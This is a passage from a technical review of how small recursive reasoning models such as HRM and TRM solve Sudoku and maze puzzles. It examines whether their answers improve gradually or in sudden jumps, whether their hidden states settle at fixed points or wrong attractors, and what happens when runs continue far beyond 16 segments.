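Ren and Liu measured HRM's loss, which is low when the model gives the correct digit in each cell a high probability. The average loss over the test puzzles declines steadily across the segments, and declines faster the longer HRM has trained. Rodrigues and Kang counted wrong cells and also found a steady decline, both for HRM and for their two recurrent networks without a hierarchy. They describe HRM's work on Sudoku as gradual refinement.

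When Ren and Liu plotted the loss on single puzzles, it dropped quickly at first and then stayed level for many segments. In some runs it remained there, while in others it suddenly fell to zero within one or a few segments. They call this sudden drop "grokking", a word researchers normally use for when a network in training abruptly starts to get new examples right, long after it has memorised the old ones. Ren and Liu conclude that the answer does not improve gradually from segment to segment.

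### How averaging turns jumps into a slope

Both kinds of curve can be correct. Suppose a model has 20 wrong cells in each of four puzzles until the segment in which it solves that puzzle:

| Wrong cells | Segment 1 | Segments 2–4 | Segments 5–8 | Segments 9–12 | Segments 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solved at segment 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle solved at segment 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
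| Puzzle solved at segment 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle solved at segment 13 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The average falls by five at a time, although no puzzle ever has 15, 10 or 5 wrong cells. With hundreds of puzzles and different solving times, the steps would blend into a smooth slope. If the model instead fixed five cells at a time in each of the four puzzles, the bottom row would be the same, so an averaged curve doesn't show which process produced it.

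Rodrigues and Kang's final scores allow a rough check. If models solve puzzles in jumps, the average number of wrong cells should depend almost entirely on how many puzzles are still unsolved. Solved puzzles have no wrong cells, so dividing the average by the unsolved share gives the number of errors per unsolved puzzle:

| Network and checkpoint | Puzzles solved | Wrong cells, average over all puzzles | Wrong cells per unsolved puzzle |
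|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Transformer, best | 51.4% | 15.1 | 31.1 |
| Recurrent Transformer, last | 25.4% | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Universal Transformer, best | 48.4% | 15.6 | 30.2 |
| Universal Transformer, last | 9.8% | 27.0 | 29.9 |
| Plain Transformer, best | 0.4% | 31.6 | 31.7 |

The last column hardly varies. After 16 segments, the puzzles a recurrent network hasn't solved contain about as many errors as the grids of a network that makes only one pass. If each segment corrected a few more cells, the unsolved grids should be much closer to the solution by then. The unsolved puzzles may have started with more errors than the others, which would hide some improvement. Even so, the recurrent networks' better averages come almost entirely from solving more puzzles completely.

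The same problem affects other evidence for gradual refinement. Freezing HRM's z_H does less damage the later it happens, but this would also be true if HRM solved each puzzle in a jump, since fewer puzzles would remain unsolved at each later segment. Rodrigues and Kang found that in puzzles HRM solves, the changes in z_H shrink from about 3.0 to 0.09 over the run. These figures are averages over 93 puzzles with different solving times, so they could easily hide a spike in each one.

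### The hidden state at the solving segment

Krishna and colleagues avoided the problem by lining up TRM's runs at the segment in which each puzzle was first solved. They then measured how much each state changes in a segment, relative to its size:

```
δ_H(t)  =  ‖ z_H(t) − z_H(t−1) ‖  /  ‖ z_H(t−1) ‖
```

A value of 0.1 means the change is a tenth as large as the state. The measure for z_L has the same form. The runs continued well past the usual 16 segments, which yielded 283 puzzles that the attention version solved late, after a long stretch of wrong answers.

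In these late-solved puzzles, the median change in z_H is 0.238 in the segment before the solution and 0.878 in the solving segment. It then falls by more than a factor of ten. The puzzles that TRM solves within 16 segments follow nearly the same curve when aligned the same way.

| Late-solved puzzles | Attention version | MLP version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 283 | 175 |
| Solving segment has the largest z_H change so far | 99.3% | 99.4% |
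| Solving segment has the largest z_L change so far | 35.3% | 74.3% |

Each of these runs has at least 16 segments before the solution, so if the largest change came at a random segment, it would coincide with the solving segment in at most 6% of puzzles. The result for z_H is far above chance, and it holds for two differently built networks. The solving segment stands out less in z_L partly because z_L is already changing a lot before the solution. In the attention version, the median change in z_L at segment 16 is 0.763 for puzzles that TRM solves later, compared with 0.025 for those it has already solved.

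The changes in z_L also don't grow before the model reaches the solution. In the MLP version, Krishna and colleagues compared the changes during the last eight segments before the solution with the changes during the previous eight. The typical difference was 0.006, too small to distinguish from zero.

The spike in z_H is also too large to come from correcting the last two or three cells. TRM rescales the vector at every grid position to the same length after each update. Even if every affected vector reversed direction, a relative change of 0.878 would require at least 19 of the 97 positions to change. The true number is probably much higher, because a reversal is the largest possible change.

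This does not mean that 19 digits change, because a position's vector can also change when the model becomes more confident about a digit it already had. Krishna and colleagues point out that many earlier segments also change the decoded grid, but with much smaller changes in z_H, so a new grid alone is not enough to explain the spike. But the solving segment may change more cells than the earlier ones did. Comparing segments that change the same number of cells would settle this, as would counting the wrong cells in the segments just before the solution.

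"All at once" here means within one segment. TRM updates z_H three times per segment, so the answer could still form in stages during those updates. Krishna and colleagues measured the states only at the ends of segments. A natural next step would be to decode z_H after each of the three updates in the segment where the model solves the puzzle.

### Puzzles without a plateau

TRM solves many Sudokus within a few segments, too few for a long plateau. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* shows a related network filling in a grid gradually. This is a single example, but it shows that recursive networks don't always solve Sudokus in one jump. Ren and Liu's curves show that HRM solves some puzzles suddenly, but not how often, because Ren and Liu don't report what share of its solved puzzles have a plateau.

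Answers to mazes mostly settle after the first step or two. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as making one dominant correction, which produces the jump in valid paths at the second segment, and then small adjustments. The jump is visible even in the average because most mazes improve at the same time, whereas averaging would hide jumps that came at different times.

Ren and Liu likewise found that HRM almost always solves a maze in the first few segments or not at all. TRM's states almost stop changing on mazes. Krishna and colleagues found that in the runs that end with the reference route, the median relative change in z_L falls from 0.44 at segment 2 to less than three millionths at segment 15.

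Extra steps do not seem to help either. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave TRM thousands more steps on Maze-Hard and accepted a correct answer at any step. Its average score stayed at 91.6%.

### What a plateau can hide

On hard Sudokus, the long flat stretch before the jump needs explaining. The model might be making no progress, making progress that doesn't appear in the decoded grid, or moving between wrong grids with about the same number of errors.

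Ren and Liu favour the view that HRM makes little progress before a late success. In their plots, most of the earlier segments cluster around a state with a wrong answer. They also started HRM from different states and found that it needed only one or two segments when it began near the correct one. They take this to mean that the earlier segments were not necessary steps towards the solution. But z_H encodes the answer, so a state near the correct one may already contain most of the solution. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that the earlier segments contribute to the solution, because starting near the correct state skips them.

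An answer can also improve suddenly after gradual progress that it didn't show. Someone solving a hard Sudoku may spend a long time ruling out digits without writing anything down, then find one digit that makes the rest easy. The number of correct cells would stay flat and then jump, even though every elimination helped.

Ren and Liu's loss measurements rule out the simplest kind of hidden gradual progress in HRM. If the model were steadily becoming more confident in the right digits, the loss would fall even while the decoded grid stayed the same. But the loss is a sum over all the cells, so setbacks in some could cancel gains in others. It also depends only on z_H, so it would miss any progress that so far existed only in z_L.

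The evidence suggests that TRM moves between wrong grids rather than staying on one. The decoded grid often changes before the solution appears, and z_L changes by about three-quarters of its own size in each segment. Other runs with equally flat error counts can behave differently. Shi and colleagues show one failed Sudoku run that becomes almost stationary and a failed run on another type of puzzle that repeats a cycle of seven steps. Ren and Liu saw HRM linger near one state in some runs and wander or oscillate in others.

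In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied how related models switch between answers. They tested FPRM and Equilibrium Reasoners on Sudoku; the latter carries two states, as TRM does. For a fixed puzzle, they started the model from thousands of slightly different states and counted the loops before the decoded answer stopped changing. On hard puzzles, almost identical starting states could need very different numbers of loops. The slower runs detoured past nearly correct grids that still contained repeated digits.

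Lai and colleagues also counted how often the decoded answer changed per loop. It changed more often on puzzles where neighbouring runs drifted further apart before meeting again at the solution, which is consistent with the model passing through several wrong answers. A tiny change in the starting state can also avoid much of a plateau, which is evidence against the idea that the plateau is a fixed amount of work the puzzle requires. They did not run these Sudoku tests on HRM or TRM, so applying the results to those models is an extrapolation.

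One of Ren and Liu's measurements suggests why a model might have to jump to leave a wrong answer. They scored grids by counting broken rules, which requires no knowledge of the solution:

```
E  =  sum of max(0, count − 1)
      over every digit in every row, column and box
```

Ren and Liu score a grid by counting its surplus repeated digits, so a row with three 7s adds 2 and a correct grid scores 0. In one puzzle that HRM solved after a long plateau, they decoded states along the straight line from the incorrect stable state to the correct one. The score rose slightly before it fell to zero, so a process that accepted only small improvements would get stuck on that line. HRM does not have to follow a straight line, and Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this score.

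No one has tested whether useful work accumulates during a plateau. An experiment could take states from early and late in the same plateau, make many copies of each with a little added noise, and count how many more segments the copies need to reach a solution. The noise is necessary because the models are deterministic, so a run restarted from one of its earlier states would repeat itself. If progress accumulates, the later copies should finish sooner on average. If they take as long as the early ones, the time already spent on the plateau has brought the model no closer to the solution.

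## Do the models settle at fixed points, and are those the right answers?

During a plateau, a run's error count stays level, but its hidden state may still be changing. Whether it is changing matters for understanding failed runs. It also matters for training HRM, because HRM's shortcut for adjusting its parameters assumes that the states have reached a fixed point.

### Why HRM's training assumes a fixed point

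HRM traces gradients through only the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as given. Wang and colleagues justify this with the theory of deep equilibrium models, networks whose output is a fixed point. They imagine an ideal HRM in which z_L settles completely in every cycle before z_H updates, and in which z_H also settles after enough cycles. Write F for one such cycle, which turns the old z_H into a new one, and θ for the network's parameters. Training needs to know how the resting state z* shifts when θ changes:

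```
z*         =  F(z*; θ)                    at rest, a cycle changes nothing
dz*/dθ     =  J · dz*/dθ  +  ∂F/∂θ        differentiate both sides
dz*/dθ     =  (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ           solve for dz*/dθ
(I − J)⁻¹  =  I + J + J² + J³ + ...       expand as a Neumann series
dz*/dθ     ≈  ∂F/∂θ                       keep only the first term
```

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the old state on each number in the new one. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The implicit function theorem guarantees the third line as long as F is smooth and I − J has an inverse. In the full series, the first term, ∂F/∂θ, is the parameters' effect on the last cycle. The term with J adds their effect on the cycle before it, the term with J² adds the one before that, and so on. Keeping only the first term saves a lot of memory, because the computer doesn't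 have to store the earlier cycles.

An example with a single number shows how large the error can be. If F(z) = 0.5z + θ, repeated updates settle at z* = 2θ, so raising θ by 1 raises z* by 2. The one-step gradient is 1, which has the right sign but half the size. If F(z) = 0.9z + θ, raising θ by 1 raises z* by 10, but the one-step gradient is still 1. With thousands of numbers, the missing terms can also change the gradient's direction.

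The approximation is therefore most accurate when each update depends little on the previous state, in which case the state settles almost at once. But Wang and colleagues designed HRM's state to keep changing over many updates, and write that convergence should ideally be very slow. Slow convergence gives the network more useful steps, but it also makes the terms the approximation omits larger.

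Jolicoeur-Martineau raises the more basic objection that HRM isn't guaranteed to reach a fixed point. A deep equilibrium model keeps iterating until its state stops changing. HRM makes only four updates in a segment, then applies the approximation to the last two, whether or not the states have settled. TRM backpropagates through a whole recursion, so it doesn't need a fixed point.

The shortcut can still train a network when its states haven't reached a fixed point. Backpropagating through the last two updates gives the exact effect of the parameters on those updates, with the incoming states held constant, so it can improve the final step from any state. Ge and colleagues' comparison with diffusion models fits this view, since a diffusion model also learns to go from an unfinished state to the answer without that state being a fixed point. Without a fixed point, however, the shortcut no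 longer approximates the gradient of the whole computation.

Running the gradient through more network calls does not always help, either. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) trained several TRM-like networks on Sudoku-Extreme. A network with two states solved 69.8% of puzzles when the gradient ran through all 21 network calls in a segment, and 75.4% when it ran through only the last seven, as in TRM. A network with a single state did better with the full gradient, solving 74.7% of puzzles compared with 67.2%.

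### Do correct answers last?

Ren and Liu report that once HRM solved a hard Sudoku from the test set, later segments no longer changed its output. Ge and colleagues found the same when they followed ten randomly chosen Sudokus through all 16 segments. HRM solved four of them, and all four stayed solved. In each of the four, the norm of the output (its length as a vector) stayed at 58.8 once the grid was correct. In the six unsolved puzzles, both the norm and the share of correct cells were still changing at the end of the run.

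Direct measurements of how much the states change also suggest that they settle. These measurements are needed because a vector can turn without changing length, so a steady norm doesn't prove that a state is at rest. Rodrigues and Kang found that the changes in HRM's z_H become very small in solved puzzles, and Krishna and colleagues found a similar drop in TRM just after the solving segment. Correct answers to hard Sudokus therefore seem to lie at or very near fixed points.

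Ren and Liu then tested HRM on puzzles far too easy for the test set, made by blanking out one row or just one cell of a finished Sudoku. HRM stayed at the right answer only about 75% of the time. In one example with a missing row, the grid was correct for the first two segments, but further updates introduced errors. More rarely, HRM never produced the right grid, even with a single cell to fill. This can happen because HRM generates all 81 cells afresh, and nothing in its design forces it to copy the clues.

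Ren and Liu blame the way HRM is trained. Every segment has to turn a very hard puzzle into its full solution, so the network is rarely trained on nearly solved puzzles. Once it is good enough to leave a partial solution for the next segment, it can get this training, but that happens late and isn't controlled. They compare HRM to a diffusion model trained only on the noisiest images and the clean ones, with no noise levels in between.

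The halting head probably makes this worse. Training on a puzzle tends to stop soon after the network solves it, so the network gets little training in keeping a correct answer unchanged.

Another, simpler explanation is that HRM trained on Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, which have dozens of blanks, and never on anything like a grid with 80 clues. The update depends on the puzzle as well as the state, so each puzzle has its own fixed points. The test shows that HRM did not learn a general rule to leave correct answers alone, but it doesn't show that the answers HRM finds on hard puzzles are unstable.

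### Training on partly solved puzzles

Ren and Liu's fix works under either explanation. For every training puzzle, they added a copy with a random share of the missing digits filled in. HRM trained on this mixture no longer failed on the easy puzzles or drifted away from correct answers. Its paths through the hidden space also became more regular, and were nearly identical for puzzles with the same row missing, even though the digits differed.

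With the extra training data, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. HRM was already keeping its correct answers on these puzzles, so the data must have helped it reach more solutions. The other 40% of puzzles remained unsolved, so most of HRM's failures on hard Sudokus have some other cause. Ren and Liu raised accuracy much further by relabelling digits and taking a vote across several training checkpoints.

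They consider instability the main cause of failure on mazes, because the state was still drifting at the end of most failed runs. But Maze-Hard's answer key marks some correct routes as wrong, so part of this drift may be movement between equally good answers.

Huang and colleagues had the same problem when they trained on these mazes. Training stayed unstable even after extensive tuning, and they attribute this to mazes with several shortest routes. Such a maze should have several correct fixed points, but training rewards only one of them and penalises the rest. They built a new dataset, Maze-Unique, in which every maze has exactly one shortest route.

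### Four kinds of run

To see what the state does during a run, Ren and Liu plotted its path in two dimensions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded states vary most, and kept the top two. They sorted the paths into four kinds:

| Ren and Liu's name | Path of the hidden state | Final grid |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments and stays there | Right |
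| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point for many segments, then leaps away and finds the solution almost at once | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates without settling | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a spurious fixed point | Wrong |

HRM settles at a wrong answer only in a non-trivial failure. Ren and Liu show one example of each kind but don't report how common they are. In Ge and colleagues' small random sample, none of the six unsolved runs had settled by the last segment. Six puzzles are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that when HRM fails to solve a puzzle within 16 segments, it usually hasn't settled at a wrong grid.

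TRM behaves similarly on other puzzles. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, trained it on six types of pencil puzzle and found quick successes, delayed successes and failures. In a delayed success, the state circles in one region for several segments, then moves abruptly to another and settles there. The halting head's estimate jumps when the state changes region. In a failure, the state keeps oscillating within a limited region without converging.

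Sghaier and colleagues call these regions "bad basins", using "basin" loosely for any region where a run stays for several segments at about the same accuracy. In the strict sense, a run with delayed success was in the correct answer's basin from the beginning, because it ends up there.

All these plots leave out most of how the state changes. HRM's z_H has 512 numbers for each of the 81 cells, more than 40,000 in total, and the plot reduces them to two. A path that seems to stop may still be moving in a direction the plot does not show, and two states that look close together may be far apart.

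### When two resting points compete

For one puzzle that HRM solved after a long delay, Ren and Liu started HRM from many places on the plane containing the wrong resting point and the right one. They recorded where the first update sent the state and how soon HRM found the solution. The updates pointed towards the nearer of the two points, and a clear line separated the starting places drawn to each. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments when it started on the correct side of the line, but otherwise it stayed near the wrong point for a long and variable time, sometimes permanently.

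Ren and Liu conclude that HRM settles at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state, whether or not it is correct. The experiment supports the part about the starting state, since shifting it modestly changed how the run went.

It's less clear that the wrong point is a true attractor, which would hold every run that starts beside it. HRM leaves the point in the normal run on this puzzle, and so do some of the runs that start beside it. The point may instead attract the state from most directions but let it move away along a few, like the saddle points that Lai and colleagues found in related models. The map also covers only one plane through a space of many thousands of dimensions, for a puzzle that Ren and Liu selected because it showed a delayed success.

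Much smaller models provide firmer evidence that wrong answers can be true attractors. Shi and colleagues trained recursive networks, whose state had only 8 or 16 numbers per cell, on 4×4 Sudokus and looked for wrong answers where the state had almost stopped changing. They then changed the input gradually and used computer-assisted proofs to follow the nearby fixed points. In 51 cases they proved that an attracting fixed point with a wrong answer met an unstable one and that both disappeared.

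This proves that trained recursive networks can have stable wrong answers. But Shi and colleagues selected the cases, so the count of 51 doesn't show how common such answers are. The proofs also don't apply to 9×9 models, which have hundreds of times as many numbers in their state.

### Why a wrong grid might hold the state

Ren and Liu suggest that spurious fixed points are grids with a low conflict count (the number of surplus repeated digits) that is hard to reduce further. HRM could in principle lower this count during a run, because computing it does not require the solution.

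Swapping two digits within one row of a solved grid leaves the row valid but creates a repeat in each of the two columns, which adds 2 to the conflict count. The total is 2 if the two cells are in the same box, and 4 if they are in different boxes, because each box then also has a repeat. Both grids have exactly two wrong cells, so the number of conflicts can differ from the number of errors.

The example also shows how a solver can get stuck at a nearly correct grid. Suppose the swapped cells share a box, and a solver corrects only one of them. The same digit now appears twice in the row, one column and the box, so the count rises from 2 to 3. Correcting the other cell brings it down to 0. A solver that changed one cell at a time and rejected any change that raised the count would never fix the swap. If the cells were in different boxes, it could fix the swap, because the count would fall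 from 4 to 3 and then to 0.

On the plane through Ren and Liu's two resting points, the wrong one lies in a shallow minimum of the conflict count. This fits the idea that HRM stays there because every small change makes the grid worse. But HRM can change many cells in one update, and Ren and Liu do not claim that it optimises the conflict count.

The conflict count ignores the clues, so a grid with a low count can still be far from the solution. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a solved grid, for example, gives another grid with no conflicts but 18 wrong cells. HRM can overwrite clues, so a process that only lowered the conflict count could end at a legal grid that solves a different puzzle.

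### The same picture in TRM

A workshop paper by Efstathiou and Balwani, *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, applied similar methods to TRM on Sudoku-Extreme. They plotted the runs along their principal components and used a sparse autoencoder to track which features were active. The paths separated within the first few recursion steps and then descended into different local minima, depending on where they started. Failed runs levelled off at a high loss and stopped exploring.

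Efstathiou and Balwani say this confirms Ren and Liu's findings on HRM, and conclude that TRM searches an attractor landscape rather than refining one answer step by step. They also brought TRM close to the best scores of the time, without retraining, by adding noise to the starting answer and making several attempts at each puzzle. According to Sghaier and colleagues, the test used only a subset of Sudoku-Extreme.

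The agreement that the starting state matters is fairly convincing, because experiments by Sghaier and colleagues also support it. They made 25 noisy runs per puzzle and counted the puzzles for which at least one run was correct. When they added noise only at the start, this was 93.6% of puzzles. When they added it only in the second half of the run, it was 85.9%, not much better than the 81.2% that TRM solved in one run without noise. Early noise evidently sends a run to a different outcome, while later noise seldom does.

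The claim that failed runs have reached stable attractors is less certain. A flat loss means the answer has stopped improving, but the state may still be changing. Krishna and colleagues found that in puzzles TRM solves only after segment 16, z_L is still changing by about three-quarters of its size at that segment. Efstathiou and Balwani's own features settle into a roughly periodic pattern, which would fit a state moving in a loop better than one at a fixed point. A loop can also be an attractor, so a failed run could be trapped even if its state keeps changing.

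Calling this "search" can also be misleading, because these results do not show TRM comparing one minimum with another. In a single run, it follows its updates from a fixed starting point. The researchers do most of the searching by restarting it from different points.

### Building a model around its fixed points

Huang and colleagues instead asked what a model would need for its stable states to be solutions, and trained one accordingly. They define attractors broadly, so a run may end in a small region or a loop as well as at a fixed point. This partly answers Jolicoeur-Martineau's objection, since a model can be drawn towards its answers without reaching a fixed point.

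Their Equilibrium Reasoners keep TRM's design, with two states, supervision after every segment and a halting head, but change two parts of training:

- *Random starts.* Each run begins from freshly drawn random states, whereas TRM always begins from the same ones. The network therefore sees the same puzzle from many starting points and has to reach the same solution from all of them.
- *Noise along the way.* Each update moves the state 95% of the way to the network's output and then adds a little random noise. This discourages the network from relying on one exact path, and it can shake a run out of a weak trap.

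The training target is the correct grid after each segment, plus the halting head's estimate, so nothing in it directly rewards keeping the state unchanged. Fixed points form because the network has to produce the same answer from many starting states and keep producing it as the run continues. *Attractor Models*, described in *Solve the Loop* (2026), explicitly treat the loop as a fixed-point problem during training and reach 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme with 27 million parameters.

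To measure how settled a state is, Huang and colleagues use the residual, the distance that one more update would move it:

```
r  =  ‖ f(z; x) − z ‖
```

A small residual means the state is close to a fixed point z*, provided that updates near z* bring states closer together. If each update shrinks distances by at least a factor L, where L is less than 1, then

```
‖z − z*‖  ≤  ‖z − f(z)‖ + ‖f(z) − f(z*)‖  ≤  r + L · ‖z − z*‖

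which gives    ‖z − z*‖  ≤  r / (1 − L)
```

For example, when L = 0.5, the distance from the state to z* is at most twice the residual. But the same bound holds around a wrong answer. To conclude that the grid is right, we also need to know that z* decodes to the solution, and by a wide enough margin that a nearby state does too. Huang and colleagues state explicitly that a low residual guarantees convergence but not correctness.

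In an Equilibrium Reasoner, settling at a fixed point and reaching the right answer usually go together. Across many combinations of run length and number of restarts, accuracy was higher when the residual was lower. That alone is weak evidence, because longer runs could lower the residual and raise accuracy for separate reasons. Huang and colleagues got stronger evidence by comparing runs of equal length. They started the model many times on each puzzle and kept the answer from the run with the smallest residual. This did at least as well as a majority vote, so among runs of equal length, the most settled one tends to be right.

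### Where the rise from 2.6% to 99.8% comes from

Huang and colleagues built up the model in stages and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme at each one:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 42 separate blocks of layers, one pass | 2.6% |
| Two blocks, reused to the same depth | 32.6% |
| 16 segments, with training after each | 74.7% |
| Two states updated at different rates | 76.5% |
| Learned halting during training | 84.8% |
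| Random starts | 86.0% |
| Noise along the way | 86.4% |
| 64 segments at test time | 93.0% |
| 64 segments from each of 128 random starts | 99.8% |

The first large gain comes from reusing the same weights. The one-pass network had 21 times as many parameters and learned 93.8% of its training puzzles, but it solved almost no new ones. By the fifth row, the model is essentially TRM and has gained 82 of the 97 points.

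The two changes meant to shape the attractors together add only 1.6 points. This gain seems to be real, since the average across five training runs rose from 84.3% to 86.2%. The remaining 13 points come from much more computation at test time. The total rise is therefore mostly a result of recursion, deep supervision and extra attempts, and only a small part comes from training for better fixed points.

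The same two changes helped far more on Maze-Unique, where they raised accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2% with no extra computation at test time. They also made the model much less sensitive to its starting state. Huang and colleagues' measure of that sensitivity fell from 28.6 to 1.3 on mazes and from 3.6 to 0.1 on Sudoku. TRM's Sudoku results already depended little on the starting state on average, which may be why the changes helped less there.

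### What this says about HRM and TRM

The most useful result for understanding TRM is that the smallest-residual rule could do worse than a majority vote when Huang and colleagues applied it to ordinary TRM. They attribute this to TRM converging to spurious attractors, so that a wrong run can be as settled as a right one, or more so. This is better evidence than a two-dimensional plot because it uses the full state and many puzzles. But it doesn't establish how many of TRM's failures settle, since a vote can beat the rule even if only a minority of runs settle at wrong answers.

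Huang and colleagues also mapped runs from 512 random starts on individual Sudokus and describe four kinds of landscape. A puzzle may have no correct attractor, a correct one alongside wrong ones, a correct one that is hard to reach, or a correct one that nearly every run reaches. Ren and Liu's puzzle with two competing points resembles the second kind. Restarting helps when the usual start misses a correct attractor, but if the puzzle has none, no amount of computation will help.

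The success of Equilibrium Reasoners shows that a network with TRM's architecture can learn to make correct answers stable and easy to reach, so the wrong resting points in ordinary TRM are not an unavoidable result of its design. It does not show that HRM or TRM works the same way. Training with random starts and noise changes the landscape, so the resulting model may have stable correct answers where TRM has none.

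Longer runs narrow the gap further. On a random sample of 2,048 test Sudokus, the ordinary TRM-style baseline solves 82% in 16 segments. With enough extra segments, it reaches the same 93% as an Equilibrium Reasoner, although it needs nearly four times as many. So some runs that had a wrong grid after 16 segments must still have been on their way to the right one.

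## When a run ends with a wrong answer, is it stuck or unfinished?

HRM and TRM normally stop after 16 segments, whether or not they have solved the puzzle. If the grid is wrong at that point, the model may have reached a state that will never change, it may be cycling through the same few grids forever, or it may be on a path that would reach the solution a few dozen segments later. The obvious test is to run the model for longer, which is easy because every segment is the same computation and the network receives no signal of how many have passed.

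### TRM continued to 512 segments

Krishna and colleagues ran this test on two released TRM checkpoints, one with self-attention and one with the MLP. They used 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, all from a list that players on a Sudoku forum had compiled of the hardest they knew. They continued each run from 16 segments to 512 without changing the weights or the input, then repeated the test with a second attention checkpoint from a separate training run. Puzzles fall into three groups according to when the model first solves them:

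| Puzzles out of 1,000 | Attention | MLP | Second attention checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: solved by segment 16 | 592 | 744 | 521 |
| Late: solved in segments 17–512 | 283 | 175 | 206 |
| Persistent: still unsolved at segment 512 | 125 | 81 | 273 |
| Share of failures at segment 16 that the model later solved | 69.4% | 68.4% | 43.0% |
| Solutions the model never lost again | 859 of 875 | 919 of 919 | 719 of 727 |

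The extra segments raise the attention version's score from 59.2% to 87.5% and the MLP version's from 74.4% to 91.9%. In both, more than two-thirds of the wrong answers at segment 16 came from runs that had not finished. This share varies between training runs. In the second attention checkpoint, which has the same architecture as the first, most wrong answers stayed wrong with the extra segments.

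These scores count a puzzle as solved from the first correct grid, even if the run later changes it. Runs rarely leave a solution, so the scores are not misleading. The attention version lost 16 of its 875 solutions but had recovered all 16 by segment 512.

Among puzzles solved late, the attention version takes a median of 62 segments, and more than 130 for a quarter of them. The MLP version's median is 43.

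The persistent puzzles are not the hardest ones for a conventional solver. The solver tdoku backtracks a median of 20 times on the attention version's persistent puzzles, compared with 24 on the late ones and 27 on the early ones. For the MLP version, the number of backtracks is almost unrelated to whether it ever solves a puzzle. The persistent puzzles may still be hard for TRM in some way that they aren't for tdoku. It would help to know whether the attention and MLP versions fail on the same puzzles.

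### Does the solving ever stop?

The quartiles of the solving times allow a rough estimate of how fast the attention version gets through its remaining puzzles:

| Segments | Unsolved at the start | Solved in this stretch | Share of remaining puzzles solved per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–33 | 408 | About 71 | 1.1% |
| 34–62 | About 337 | About 71 | 0.8% |
| 63–130 | About 266 | About 71 | 0.5% |
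| 131–512 | About 196 | About 71 | 0.1% |

The last column falls about tenfold, whereas it would stay level if every unsolved puzzle had the same chance of being solved in every segment. Permanently trapped runs would cause such a fall, because they would make up a growing share of the remaining puzzles, but so would a mix of quicker and slower puzzles, because the quicker ones would be solved first. We therefore can't tell from the curve how many of the 125 persistent runs would eventually succeed. If the last rate held, half of them would succeed within about 600 more segments.

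A late run may be getting closer to the solution in a way its grid doesn't show, or it may be moving around without getting closer until it happens to enter a region that leads there. Both would produce the same table, so calling a run "unfinished" doesn't mean it is partway to the answer.

### Other puzzles gain much less

Shi and colleagues also ran their test of extra steps on puzzles other than mazes. They allowed up to 6,400 steps and again accepted a correct answer at any step. The scores are averages over three trained networks. Nurikabe, Tapa and Heyawake are pencil puzzles in which the solver shades cells.

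| Puzzle | Standard run | Up to 6,400 steps | Share of failures that more steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0% | 98.2% | 87% |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6% | 91.6% | None |
| Nurikabe | 83.8% | 84.9% | 7% |
| Tapa | 72.8% | 75.4% | 10% |
| Heyawake | 86.4% | 87.8% | 10% |

So most of TRM's failures on Sudoku are unfinished runs, but on the other four puzzles most failures persist however long the model runs. The same networks solved practically all of the failed mazes when Shi and colleagues altered the input, for example by writing in a guess for one cell, and restarted from the usual state. With the original input, runs from that state reach a wrong answer and stay there.

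Measurements of the hidden state on mazes fit this. In Krishna and colleagues' maze test, 21 outputs were not valid routes. By segment 16 of those runs, z_L was changing by only about 0.2% of its size per segment. That is over a thousand times more than in the runs that matched the answer key, but z_L is still nearly at rest compared with an unsolved Sudoku, where it changes by about 75%.

### Measuring whether a state is stable

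A state that keeps moving has not reached a fixed point, but it could still be caught in a stable loop. To find out how firmly a run is held to its course, Krishna and colleagues measured what one segment does to small disturbances. From the Jacobian J of a whole segment, they calculated two numbers:

```
d      =  (s_next − s) / ‖s_next − s‖          direction of travel
γ      =  ‖J d‖                                gain along that direction
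σ_max  =  largest ‖J v‖ for any v of length 1   worst-case gain
```

A gain of 0.25 means that the segment shrinks a small displacement to a quarter of its size. When the steps are small, the gain along the direction of travel is roughly the length of the next step divided by the length of the current one, so a value below 1 means that the run is slowing down.

The full matrix would have nearly ten billion entries, so Krishna and colleagues estimated the gains without writing it out. They did this for 50 puzzles from each group at five points in the run, which gave 750 states per model. These are the medians for the attention version:

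| Group | Gain along direction of travel, segment 16 | Same, segment 512 | Worst-case gain, segment 16 | Same, segment 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.25 | 25.7 | 26.8 |
| Late | 2.28 | 0.31 | 392.2 | 26.9 |
| Persistent | 3.44 | 2.09 | 529.4 | 316.9 |

At segment 16, the late puzzles look much more like the persistent ones than like the early ones. By segment 512, when the model has solved them, they look like the early ones. The pattern is the same in the MLP version, where the gain along the direction of travel is about 0.47 for solved puzzles and 2.82 for persistent ones.

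A gain of 2.09 shows that neighbouring states are moving apart, but the steps of a persistent run need not double in length every segment. The calculation holds only for tiny displacements, and these runs take large steps. TRM's rescaling also keeps the state from growing without limit.

Krishna and colleagues confirmed this with a more direct test. At segment 256, they added a disturbance to z_L a ten-thousandth the size of the whole state and followed it for 16 segments. Their median growth rates imply that the disturbance shrank to about a ninetieth of its size in solved runs but grew about 4,500-fold in persistent runs, until the disturbed and undisturbed states differed by nearly half the size of the state.

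Such a small disturbance would die out if the state were resting at a stable wrong answer or moving in a stable loop, so the typical persistent Sudoku run is doing neither. Its motion is chaotic in the technical sense, meaning it follows fixed rules but a tiny change soon puts it on a different course.

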